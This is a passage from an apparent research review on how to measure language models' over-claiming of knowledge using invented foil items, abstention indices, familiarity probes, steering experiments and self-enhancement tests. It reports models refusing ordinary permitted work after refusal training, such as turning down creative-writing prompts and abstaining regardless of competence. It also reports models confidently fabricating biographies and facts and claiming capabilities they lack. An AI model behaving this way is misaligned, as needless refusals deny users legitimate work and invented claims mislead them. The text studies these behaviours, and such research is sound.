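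The table shows one way to code them.

| Reply | To a real item | To a foil |
|---|---|---|
| "This does not exist" | Miss, also recorded as a false denial | Correct rejection |
| "I have no information on this" | Miss, to be checked by asking for an answer anyway | Correct rejection |
| "As an AI, I am not familiar with things" | No response, counted separately | No response, counted separately |

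Researchers should distinguish a model's claim that an item does not exist from its admission that it doesn't recognize the item, even though both score the same. A model may deny that a term exists only because it doesn't recognize it. Researchers can check for this by measuring how often the model denies the existence of obscure real terms. If it does so about as often as it denies foils, its denials show only that it lacks information, however confidently they are worded.

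The existing data rarely allow this comparison. Jung and Gonen put "I don't know this term" and "I cannot confirm that this term exists" in the same category. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, told models to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise a name, so the replies cannot show this distinction.

Leaving out blanket replies is reasonable if they are equally common for real items and foils. If they are more common for foils, the model is reacting to the item, and leaving them out would hide some of its ability to tell real items from foils. It is therefore best to calculate the scores twice, once without blanket replies and once counting them as unclaimed items.

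### Random and selective abstention

Suppose a model claims 95% of the real items and 40% of the foils, and its developer then trains it to abstain more. The table shows three possible results.

| Model | H | F | d′ | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | .95 | .40 | 1.90 | +0.70 |
| Abstains at random on half of all items | .475 | .20 | 0.78 | −0.45 |
| Raises its threshold and changes nothing else | .60 | .05 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
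| Abstains selectively | .90 | .05 | 2.93 | −0.18 |

The model that abstains at random looks modest and ignorant, though its knowledge is unchanged. The training has halved both rates, and the formulas count each missing claim as an item the model doesn't know. If blanket replies replaced all the missing claims, excluding those replies from the calculation would restore the original rates of .95 and .40.

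In the third row, an item must be more familiar before the model claims to know it. This removes most of the foil claims but also more than a third of the hits. The accuracy index stays the same because the model is no better at distinguishing real items from foils.

The selective model loses almost no hits. A higher threshold alone can't produce this result, so the training must have taught the model to use information that it didn't use in its earlier answers, or improved its knowledge in some other way.

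The bias index falls in all three cases, so a drop doesn't show which one occurred. The index can also rank models misleadingly on over-claiming. The random abstainer claims four times as many foils as the selective model but has a lower bias score.

### Which kind occurs

Jung and Gonen found that many models abstained often on foils and rarely on common real concepts. But the three that abstained most on foils (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on the real concepts, so their good performance on foils may come partly from a general tendency to abstain.

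That tendency seems limited. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and item set, abstention on foils correlated .31 with abstention on common concepts and .78 with abstention on rare ones. Some of the abstention on common concepts is also unrelated to caution, since a model may reasonably reply that a familiar idea has no particular place of origin.

The high correlation with rare concepts makes the hit rate harder to interpret. When models abstained on rare concepts, they admitted ignorance, guessed at a typing error or asked for context in a similar mix to their abstentions on foils. A model that says it has no information about a rare real term may be telling the truth, so common items are better for detecting indiscriminate abstention.

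Comparing the same model before and after training is more direct. Becker and colleagues gave their models UnknownBench, a benchmark that pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones. In one of its three parts, the unanswerable questions are about invented concepts. Training on the rewritten answers raised recall, the share of these questions that the model refused, from 43.9% to 66.3%. Precision, the share of refusals that were for unanswerable questions, dropped from 79.0% to 71.4%.

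The test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so counting any answer as a claim converts these figures into H and F. H falls from .88 to .73 and F from .56 to .34. The accuracy index barely changes, from 1.04 to 1.05, while the bias index drops from +0.67 to +0.10, which is almost exactly what a higher threshold would produce. The model became no better at telling invented concepts from real ones. It made more correct decisions overall (69.9% instead of 66.1%) only because it had been answering too readily before.

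On the other two parts of UnknownBench, the accuracy index, calculated by the same conversion, rose from 0.72 to 0.88 for questions where an invented concept replaced a real noun, but fell from 1.37 to 1.12 for questions with false premises. Becker and colleagues also found that almost all the extra refusals in the biography test were for people about whom the ordinary model had made things up. A higher threshold could also explain this, because it removes the claims with the weakest support first.

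Other training makes models abstain less selectively. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of questions that models answer from retrieved documents and their own knowledge, includes two Trust-Align models, which developers had fine-tuned to abstain. The smaller one correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before the fine-tuning, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 50.3% to 52.2%, whereas it should have risen sharply if the model had mostly skipped questions it would have got wrong. The larger model's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 57.4%.

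So among answerable questions, these models abstained almost regardless of whether they would have been right, though they still abstained much more on unanswerable questions. *DeclineCraft* describes the fine-tuning as moving models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining rather than improving that trade-off. The result may be somewhat worse than that. If the original models attempted about 96% to 98% of answerable questions, as the reported accuracies imply, the accuracy index fell from 1.6 to 1.1 for the smaller model and from 1.9 to 1.1 for the larger one.

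### The Refusal Index

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed the Refusal Index for this problem in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* The index is the rank correlation between how likely a model is to refuse a question and how likely it is to get it wrong. It would be 1 if the model were always more likely to refuse as its chance of error rose, and 0 if it refused at random.

Pan and colleagues ask the questions in two passes. In the first, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, they repeat only the questions it refused and tell it that it must answer. They then sort the questions into four groups by whether the model first refused and whether its eventual answer was right. They assume that the tendencies to refuse and to err follow a joint normal distribution, estimate the correlation ρ that best fits the four counts, and convert it to a rank correlation with the formula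 (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions, the index for 16 models ranged from .12 to .52. Their refusals were not random, but they were far from well placed. A high refusal rate did not guarantee a high index. Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.5-Air both answered about 5% of the questions correctly and refused nearly three quarters, but their indices were .49 and .15 because Qwen mostly refused questions it would have got wrong, while GLM refused many more that it could have answered.

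Pan and colleagues also varied the first-pass instructions from bold to very cautious, along with the number of refusals among the ten example answers. For the five models they analysed in detail, the refusal rate had a standard deviation of 39% of its mean across the four versions, compared with 9% for the index. These changes mostly affected how often the models refused and had little effect on whether they refused the right questions. The exception was Gemma 3 12B, whose index varied by 23%. This model also made the most false claims in Jung and Gonen's main comparison.

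The model's family was the best predictor of the index. Both Claude models did better than expected from their accuracy, and all the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse. Pan and colleagues attribute this to differences in training.

The index can't be calculated from foils alone, because every substantive answer about a foil is wrong, so error doesn't vary and can't be correlated with refusal. For test sets without right answers, Pan and colleagues added an equal number of answerable questions. They also warn that the index may not apply to other kinds of refusal, such as declining a dangerous request.

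### Models that never refuse

Li and Shi mainly studied how widely known people and products are, but their data also show how much models differ in their willingness to admit ignorance. They asked 36 models about 4,685 real people and things, giving each name with a short description. A second model judged whether each answer contained a specific, true fact that wasn't in the question. An item's NameRank is the share of models that passed.

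Some of the models often refused, while others always produced a confident biography. Both kinds could get the same score on an obscure name, because a refusal and an invented biography each count as a failure to recognise it. A familiarity test would instead count the refusal as a miss and the biography as a hit, so the model that invented the biography would appear more knowledgeable.

About 34% of the answers that were not refusals contained no specific fact that the judge could verify. Some were vague or only repeated the description, so not all of them were invented. But if a researcher counts every substantive answer about a real item as a hit, refusal training will seem to reduce a model's knowledge, even though part of what it removes is false hits.

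### Training models to reason

Many recent models have had further training that rewards them for solving problems step by step, which seems to make them abstain less. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained on fewer of the questions that called for it, even in mathematics and science, where they had received the most training. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar decline in seven reasoning models.

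Liang and colleagues also note that reinforcement learning can encourage models to guess, which fits the grading explanation.

A reasoning model's steps may express more doubt than its answer. *AbstentionBench* found reasoning that expressed uncertainty but ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that models showed signs of recognising that a question had no answer, then answered it anyway. Its remedy is to monitor the model for these signs and steer it towards abstaining. In an over-claiming test, researchers should score the final answer and code the reasoning separately, to distinguish a model that doubts a foil before claiming to know it from one that shows no doubt.

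Reasoning doesn't always reduce abstention. Pan and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. Its index was .34 both times, and it refused 71% of the time with reasoning and 68% without. Its training is the same in both modes, so the comparison changes only how it answers. Becker and colleagues gave the biography test to versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from successive stages of training. The version from the end of supervised fine-tuning refused 9 of the 500 biographies. After training on preferences between pairs of answers, the model refused 200, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, it refused 229. Reinforcement learning slightly increased abstention here, so its effect probably depends on what the developers reward.

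### Separating caution from knowledge

Researchers first need to test real items and foils together, in the same format, and report both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A model that rejects every foil and half of the common real items is abstaining too broadly, which a list of foils alone would not reveal. When the model says it doesn't know a real item, researchers can ask again and require an answer, as Pan and colleagues did. A correct definition shows that the model abstained on something it knew, but a wrong one is less informative because the model may have guessed badly. This second pass can't correct the false-alarm rate, because forcing a model to define a foil makes it invent something.

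Next, the researcher can vary the instructions from cautious to bold and calculate H and F for each version. If only the threshold moves, d′ stays roughly constant. If the model is abstaining at random, H and F change by the same proportion, so H/F stays constant, as in the example (.95/.40 and .475/.20 are both about 2.4). The instructions have to differ substantially. When Li and Shi tried four phrasings of the request to answer "unknown", the overall recognition rate stayed between 50% and 53%.

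Telling a model to answer boldly shows how much its claims of knowledge can change and whether its accuracy changes with them. It doesn't show how the model would have answered without refusal training. The instruction itself encourages the model to claim more, much like the instruction to impress in Paulhus's third study, and some trained refusals may remain.

Comparing versions of a model from before and after a stage of training is the best way to measure what that stage did. In OLMo 3, for example, most of the increase in refusals came with the preference training. This comparison can't show which training examples were responsible, or prove that the model's knowledge stayed the same. The earliest version may also need worked examples in the prompt to answer questions at all, which introduces another difference. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely release earlier versions,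 so this method mostly works for open models.

The last method pairs each real item with a foil and requires the model to choose which one it knows better. General caution should affect both items equally and so cancel out. Under the equal-width assumption, the chance of choosing the real item is Φ(d′/√2). In the example, that is 91% for both the original model and the random abstainer, which have the same knowledge, and 98% for the selective model. A result near 91% would show that the random abstainer's d′ of 0.78 was misleading.

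Li and Shi ran a version of this test with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though they also allowed the answers "equal" and "neither". In 684 trials, they paired a fictional name with a real one that the model had shown it knew. A model preferred the fictional name once. When both names were real but the model knew only one, it declined to choose 14% to 23% of the time. These models were more likely to under-claim than to claim something fictional.

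The pairs were probably too easy to separate good models, and a harder test would match foils with obscure real items. Li and Shi did not test the smaller models in their panel, which were more prone to invent facts about fictional names. The choices also may not have measured each model's own knowledge, since they followed how widely known a name was among all 36 models more closely than the choosing model's own demonstrated knowledge. Because a forced choice removes the effect of the threshold for claiming knowledge, it can't measure over-claiming. A model could choose the real item every time and still claim to know every foil when asked about it alone.

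### Low scores and modesty

A low over-claiming score is weak evidence of a modest self-image in a student, and weaker evidence in a model trained to abstain. The developer may have rewarded "I don't know", removed unfamiliar facts from the training answers, or written cautious instructions that the researcher never sees. Each of these can lower the false-alarm rate even if the model does not have a low opinion of its knowledge.

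The refusals can also spread to requests that don't depend on factual knowledge. Becker and colleagues gave the model trained on their rewritten answers a test of following instructions, and it refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly creative-writing tasks. A habit of refusing, learned from the training examples, is a more likely explanation than modesty about factual knowledge, which is no reason to turn down creative writing. The same habit would lower the model's score on a list of foils.

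## Checking whether the model mistook the invented item for a real one

A model that claims to know "cholarine" may have mistaken it for something real, as a person who half remembers chlorine might. It may also have answered without recognising anything. Each counts as a false alarm, but only the first is an error of recognition. If the model's parameters are public, a researcher can try to tell the two apart by examining the model's internal activity after it has processed the question and before it starts to answer.

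### The familiarity signal

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether the name in a question is real. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks the activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once, which makes it easier to work out what each one responds to. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs to see whether the answer changes. A probe can show that the activations contain information about familiarity with the name, but showing that this information can affect the answer requires an intervention such as steering.

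Much of the current work on familiarity builds on *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). In it, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some components that were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. The components that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

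In one of their examples, which is close to an over-claiming test, the component for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", each a slight alteration of a famous name or title. A foil can evidently look very like a real item without producing a familiarity signal, although these few examples don't show how often that happens.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model. When they strengthened the unknown-name component, the smaller Gemma refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also refused to answer about a well-known basketball player. When they removed that component from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name component made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in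 the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added components were also about twice the size of the model's own activations, so they may have less influence in normal use.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the directions they revealed changed refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training reused an existing mechanism. If so, the familiarity signal comes from pretraining, and refusal training connects it to refusals.

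They also asked, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", and repeated the question with other names. This is roughly the closest the study comes to a familiarity rating. The model leaned towards yes even for unknown names. Strengthening the known-name component pushed it slightly further towards yes, while strengthening the unknown-name component for known names pushed it towards no. The components therefore had some influence on whether the model said it knew a name, but not enough to overcome its lean towards yes.

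Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A "can't answer" response is on by default, and recognising a name suppresses it. The model therefore answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

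The same thing can happen without any interference. If Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the recognition may still switch off its default refusal, and it then makes something up. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the mechanism for judging whether a name is known appears to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about it. A foil with familiar parts could plausibly trigger the first mechanism even when the second has nothing to retrieve. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the same error may have other causes.

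### A test with 1,440 Polish names

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested the signal on a larger scale. He collected the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and added 240 invented names that follow normal Polish patterns. The real names range from famous to almost unknown, with equal numbers from each tenth of the range of Wikipedia page views. He searched for the invented names to check that they didn't belong to any real person or place, and matched them to the real ones in length.

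Twelve models from four families were given questions in Polish, such as "Who is X? Answer in one sentence", and their activations were recorded at the last token of the question. Two of the families, Bielik and PLLuM, had special training in Polish, while Gemma 4 and Qwen3 are general multilingual models.

Probes separated real from invented names in every family. For the largest model in each, the area under the ROC curve (.5 is chance) ranged from .86 for Qwen3 to .93 for Bielik. In the Polish-trained families, the probe's score also rose with a name's popularity, with average correlations of .28 to .57, compared with at most .11 in the other families. Training text seems to affect this correlation more than model size does. The correlation was .19 for Llama 3.1 8B and .36 for the PLLuM model made by training it further on Polish.

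The signal had little to do with whether the models answered. Brzezinka checked one model from each family for refusals. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 each gave 1,600 answers, 400 of them about invented names, and never refused. Gemma-4-12B refused 44% of the time for real names and 62% for invented ones.

If we count every answer as a claim, Gemma's refusals give a d′ of 0.43. The probe of its activations had an area under the curve of .87, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6 under the equal-width assumption. The activations therefore held much more information about which names were real than Gemma's behaviour reflected. Some refusals had little to do with ignorance, since Gemma refused more than half the time for real people but only 3% for cities, which Brzezinka describes as caution about biographies.

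### Steering the refusals

Brzezinka could test whether familiarity affects refusal in only one of these models, Gemma-4-12B. He used an earlier, smaller set of 126 athletes. He computed a familiarity direction at one layer by subtracting the average activations for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones. He then added this direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered.

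| Athletes (42 in each group) | Refusals without steering | Change | Refusals after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | Familiarity subtracted | 100% |
| Obscure but real | 81% | Familiarity added | 0% |
| Invented | 64% | Familiarity added | 0% |

With steering, Gemma's refusals for obscure and invented athletes combined fell from 73% to zero, and it wrote fluent biographies instead. Steering along random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and mostly produced nonsense, so the effect didn't come simply from disturbing the model. Without steering, Gemma refused to write about obscure real athletes at least as often as invented ones, which suggests that it was responding to unfamiliarity rather than detecting that a name was made up.

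This is strong evidence that the direction can control refusals, but the experiment covered only one model and one kind of name. Brzezinka also tested the direction on the same athletes he had used to find it, although in a separate check it distinguished other athletes almost as well. He applied it throughout the answer, whereas the natural signal arises when the model reads the name. The result does not establish that Gemma normally uses this direction to decide whether to refuse.

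Work on smaller models also suggests caution. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that steering Qwen3-1.7B along any of three quite different directions made most false answers open like refusals. Only about a third of these became complete refusals, and making the model start with the same words, without steering, worked equally well. Steering the other way turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that steering controls how the answer opens rather than the knowledge behind it.

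A direction that changes refusals may therefore be unrelated to recognition. Brzezinka's direction is less open to this objection because he derived it from how well known the athletes were rather than from the model's refusals. He also found a refusal direction in a later layer that pointed a different way.

### Familiar names and natural-looking names

A probe might be detecting odd-looking names rather than names the model doesn't know. Brzezinka matched the invented names to the real ones for length but not for how natural their spelling was. A classifier that saw only the spelling separated real from invented names with an area under the curve of .79. The probes beat this by .07 to .15, so spelling could explain a good part of their success, but not all of it.

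Kazei recommends always comparing a probe with the best classifier that uses only the question. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe predicting whether the answer would be correct beat the question-only classifiers by at most three percentage points, which was within the noise.

Brzezinka's earlier study of four Bielik models, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), has a better control. He compared famous athletes with obscure real ones, so neither group had invented spellings. He separated the two groups almost perfectly (.97 to 1.00) using a measure of how concentrated the activations were. But the same measure also separated obscure athletes from invented ones (.70 to .82), though both should have been about equally unfamiliar. Either the measure was responding to something about the form of invented names, or the models were slightly familiar with the obscure athletes.

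If a researcher trains a probe for an over-claiming test to separate real items from invented ones, the probe will use anything that distinguishes them, including spelling. It will then tend to score every invented item as unfamiliar, even one the model has mistaken for a real term, which hides the error the researcher is looking for.

It would be better to train the probe only on real items, contrasting those the model can define with obscure ones it can't, and then apply it to the foils. This proposal would need its own validation, because the main studies of the signal used names of people, places and creative works. A probe that works on footballers' names may not work on chemical terms like "cholarine".

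### Combining the signal with the claim

A researcher with a validated probe could sort each response to a foil by whether the familiarity signal was high or low and whether the model claimed to know the item. In the table, "answering policy" means what the model has learned from its training and instructions about when to answer.

| Familiarity signal | Model claims to know the foil | Model does not claim to know it |
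|---|---|---|
| High | Probably false recognition | Caution prevented a false claim |
| Low | The answering policy overrode the signal | Correct rejection, consistent with the signal |

The natural way to judge whether a score is "high" or "low" is to compare it with the model's own scores on real items it knows and real items it doesn't. Even then, if the two groups of scores are equally spread out, an area of .86 to .93 means that a cutoff halfway between them would misclassify 14% to 22% of the foils. That error rate is too high to draw a conclusion about a single answer to "cholarine", though a researcher could still compare large groups of foils.

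If false recognition causes most of a model's claims, the familiarity signal should be clearly higher for the foils it claims than for those it rejects. Brzezinka found little sign of this in Gemma-4-12B. Among obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity score barely predicted which ones the model would refuse (area under the curve of about .6, not clearly different from chance), while activations in later layers predicted the refusals very well (.96 to .98). For these names at least, the decision to answer seems to have depended mostly on something other than familiarity.

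Other models also make claims when the signal is low. In Brzezinka's earlier study, the Bielik models produced only two refusals and one hedged reply in 2,520 answers, although their activations distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, found the same mismatch in the Pythia models. Because these models were all trained on a single public collection of text, the researchers could search it to confirm that their invented names rarely appeared there. Probes separated real from invented names with an area under the curve above .90 in models with more than two billion parameters. Yet when the models completed phrases such as "Allan Peiper was born in", they strongly preferred a specific place to a safe, general answer like "his hometown", even if the person was invented.

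A low-signal claim rules out false recognition only as far as we can trust the probe. The model may still be guessing because its developer's tests rewarded guesses, going along with a question that assumes the item exists, or presenting itself as knowledgeable. The last of these would be the closest to impression management, but the signal does not distinguish between them, so a low-signal claim is not in itself evidence of self-enhancement. Pythia's invented birthplaces, for example, are hard to explain as showing off, since a base model is only continuing a sentence.

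Researchers have looked inside models for evidence of the compliance explanation. *H-Neurons* (2025) identifies units, typically under 0.1% of a model's total, whose activity predicts hallucinations. It proposes that they drive "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of telling the truth. The follow-up evidence is mixed. When *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) switched such units off in three models, the hallucination rate changed by only 0.2 percentage points. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found significant effects on accuracy, but no good evidence that they came from these specific units rather than a larger group that includes them. Compliance remains a plausible reason for claiming a foil, but researchers cannot yet detect it from a few neurons.

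### When the model "knew better"

A low-signal claim may have a simpler explanation than that the model secretly knew it didn't know the item. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give such an explanation for a similar case. They asked a very small Qwen3 model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model answered yes every time, but a probe could separate valid from invalid conclusions with an area under the curve of .96.

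Most of that information had reached the model's output. The model always scored "yes" above "no", but by a wider margin for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (area under the curve .89). Moving the cutoff by a fixed amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without any access to the model's internals. In the terms of the over-claiming test, the model had good accuracy, meaning it distinguished valid from invalid conclusions well, and an extreme bias towards "yes".

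A model that says it has heard of every foil may just have a habit of saying yes. A researcher can check by also asking the opposite question, "Is this term unfamiliar to you?" When Villuri and colleagues negated their question, their model still mostly answered yes. A model that answers yes to both questions about cholarine has this habit, so its claim to know the term is weak evidence that it overrates its own knowledge.

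### Closed models

Outside researchers cannot use any of the internal methods on most commercial models. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard interface returns only the final text and discards the internal computation that could help distinguish knowledge from fabrication. The developer could run a probe or a steering experiment, but other researchers would have to rely on its results. They also cannot directly reuse a probe from an open model, because each probe is fitted to one model's activations.

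If the developer makes output probabilities available, the difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" is probably the best substitute, because it can rank invented items below real ones even when the model says yes to all of them. It still can't distinguish false recognition from a policy of answering yes, since either could raise an invented item's score.

The researcher can also ask the same question several times and compare the answers. A model that knows who someone is should keep giving the same facts, while one that is making them up may change them each time. Semantic entropy measures this by grouping the answers by meaning and calculating how widely they are spread across the groups. In Brzezinka's Bielik study, which used five answers per athlete, it separated famous athletes from invented ones at .71 to .83, which is useful but worse than the internal measures.

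The method did worse on his larger set of names, where it reached .75 for Bielik but only .48, about chance, for both Gemma and Qwen3. That set includes many obscure real people, and a model may be just as inconsistent about them as about invented ones. Refusals are also a problem, because a model that declines every time is perfectly consistent.

*DECK* (2026) finds that when a model confidently repeats a fabrication, checks based on agreement between its answers, on token probabilities and on another model's judgement all fail. Probing the internals of one open model helped only modestly, as two layers gave weak signals (.63 and .61) and a third gave none. However, not all the questions in that test were about invented names, and some were unanswerable for other reasons.

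The content of repeated answers may reveal more than their consistency. If a model describes cholarine ten times and each description fits chlorine, it has probably mistaken one word for the other. If it describes a dye, then a vitamin, then a mineral, there is no sign that it confused cholarine with a particular real substance. A fabrication repeated across answers could still look like a mistaken identity, but the comparison requires only the model's text.

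## Testing for a flattering self-image

Researchers need evidence that a model's errors systematically favour the model before they can call its false claim to know "cholarine" self-enhancement. The familiarity signal can't provide this. Experiments that vary the items, the instructions and whose knowledge the model rates would provide better evidence.

Psychologists have run most of these experiments on people. Apparently no one has published a study that runs any of them on a language model with invented items, so the tests described here are proposals. But researchers have studied how models answer questionnaires, describe themselves and judge their own work, and those results affect what the tests could show.

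### What a self-enhancement reading requires

A claim is self-enhancing only if it places the model above someone else. If a model claims to know cholarine, and also claims that every chemist and every other assistant knows it, the model is wrong about cholarine but has not rated itself above them.

A model with a flattering self-image should also over-claim more on subjects that are creditable to know, so it should claim to know invented theorems more readily than invented horoscope columns. People's over-claiming correlates with narcissism only in fields they value, according to the Paulhus Lab, and would-be accounts clerks over-claimed most on topics relevant to the job.

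The claims should also go along with other signs of self-favouring, such as a model overrating its own answers. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) concerns models that claim capabilities they don't have, which may be another such sign and is closely related to over-claiming. A researcher could test for this by listing real and nonexistent capabilities together. A false claim would then be about the model itself, so it would be harder to explain as a confusion between two similar words.

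What makes a model look good is less obvious. Many developers reward admissions of ignorance, so "I don't know that term" may be the most flattering answer. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, found something similar with self-esteem. He gave four models every pairing of 32 qualities and asked which quality in each pair a future update should improve. Honesty won 84% of its comparisons and pride won 10%, the lowest share. Claude Sonnet 5 chose pride 18% of the time when the update was for itself and 37% of the time when it was for another AI assistant.

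Yazan suggests that training may have made pride out of character for an assistant, though the models may also have treated their self-esteem as already sufficient. If he is right about training, a model managing the impression it makes might claim to know fewer foils, so a low score would not rule out self-enhancement. Before the test, independent judges should therefore rate how good an assistant would look for knowing each item and for admitting that it doesn't.

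### Four other explanations

False recognition is the simplest alternative explanation for over-claiming, since it doesn't depend on the model's opinion of itself. It could also inflate a model's claims about its abilities. *Mirage of Mastery* (2025) reports that models changed their judgement of whether they could do a task in over 45% of cases after slight changes to the task. It concludes that the models draw confidence from memorised solutions. The reversals show that the judgements were unstable, but they are weaker evidence of the cause.

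A model may also claim to know a nonexistent item because the question presupposes that the item is real. GPT-OSS seemed to accept this kind of presupposition when Jung and Gonen asked it what invented terms meant. If this explains the claims, they should be more common when the question more strongly implies that the item is real, and just as common when the question is about somebody else's knowledge.

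A third possibility is that a model claims foils because it tends to agree with anything. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured this tendency with statements and their opposites, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and the researchers reversed the ratings for the opposite statements and took the difference between the two averages. A respondent who fully agreed with everything would score 4, and people average about zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5.

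Newer models have the same problem. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. People who agreed more with statements such as "I worry about things" agreed less with opposites such as "I keep my cool", with correlations between −.69 and −.82 across five traits. Among the models, the correlations ran from +.61 to +.81, meaning that models that gave higher ratings to one kind of statement also tended to give higher ratings to its opposite.

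If ρ is this correlation, and trait and habit are independent, habit accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents. That is 81% to 90% for the models and 9% to 16% for people. Proprietary models had less of this bias than open ones, but more than the average person.

Some models leaned towards the low end of the scale, so "agreeing" does not quite describe the tendency. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found a bias towards "no". He took questions with two labelled answers, mostly about legal texts, and rephrased them as yes/no questions. In English, answers equivalent to "no" rose by between 31% and 203% in the five models he tested. Four of the five also said "no" more often when he asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant the opposite. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

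Other models have shown the opposite tendency, including Gemma 2 when Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it knew a player. Such tendencies could raise or lower a foil score, so researchers have to measure them for each model.

The last rival explanation is that the model is playing a knowledgeable assistant. Post-training gives it a character that usually has the answer, and claiming to know a term may be part of that character. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three models from 2024 to answer science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models reported more confidence as experts and less as laymen, although their accuracy was similar. This explanation is hard to separate from self-enhancement because a model playing an expert should also claim to know things that are creditable to know.

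### What each explanation predicts

For each explanation, the table lists the results we should expect from six tests if it were the main cause of a model's foil claims. Several causes may operate together.

| Test | Self-enhancement | False recognition | Presupposition | Habit of agreeing | Knowledgeable role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foils that are creditable, neutral or embarrassing to know | Most claims on creditable foils, fewest on embarrassing ones | No difference if all resemble real terms equally | No difference | No difference | More claims where an expert assistant would be expected to know |
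| Ratings for itself, a similar model and an average expert | Higher for itself than for the similar model | Same for the similar model, perhaps higher for the expert | Same for all | Same for all | Same for the similar model, no higher than for the expert |
| Warning that some items are foils | Fewer claims, but still most on creditable foils | Fewer claims, with the rest on close look-alikes | Large drop | Little change | A drop if caution suits the role |
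| Instructions to be honest or to impress | More creditable claims when impressing, some excess even when honest | Little change | Little change | Little change | Claims follow whichever role the instruction suggests |
| Easy or hard quiz beforehand | More claims after the easy quiz, in that subject | Little change | Little change | More claims only if the quiz produced many "yes" answers | More claims if the quiz casts the model as an expert |
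| Reversed rating scale | Same familiarity once recoded | Same | Same | Recoded familiarity moves towards the middle of the scale | Same |

Self-enhancement and the knowledgeable role predict similar results in most rows. The comparison with a similar model separates them best, because a model that is only playing a knowledgeable assistant has no reason to rate its knowledge above that of another assistant in the same role.

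After a warning, it is more useful to look at which items a model still claims to know than at how many, because the warning is also an instruction to be careful. Narcissistic students still over-claimed more than others after a warning, and the equivalent result for a model would be a continued preference for creditable foils.

Instructions to impress have a similar weakness, since models are trained to follow instructions. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models 50 fictional personalities to adopt and told them to answer a personality questionnaire either honestly or to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, the instruction to impress significantly shifted every model's answers in the flattering direction on all five traits. This shows that models can inflate a self-description on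 request, but they were describing assigned characters, and the result doesn't show what they do unasked.

Adding a condition with no instruction to an over-claiming test would help show which of the other conditions the model's default behavior resembles. If a model claims to know 12% of creditable foils when told to answer honestly, 35% when told to impress, and 33% with no instruction, its default is close to showing off. A default of 13% would be close to its honest answers.

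Okada and colleagues also had the models choose between two statements that were about equally flattering, and only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. An over-claiming test could instead pair two foils that are equally plausible but differ in how flattering they are to know, and ask the model which one it knows better. A habit of agreeing can't affect the choice, and the question implies equally that both foils exist. If the model repeatedly chose the more flattering foil, that would be evidence that it was enhancing itself or playing the knowledgeable role.

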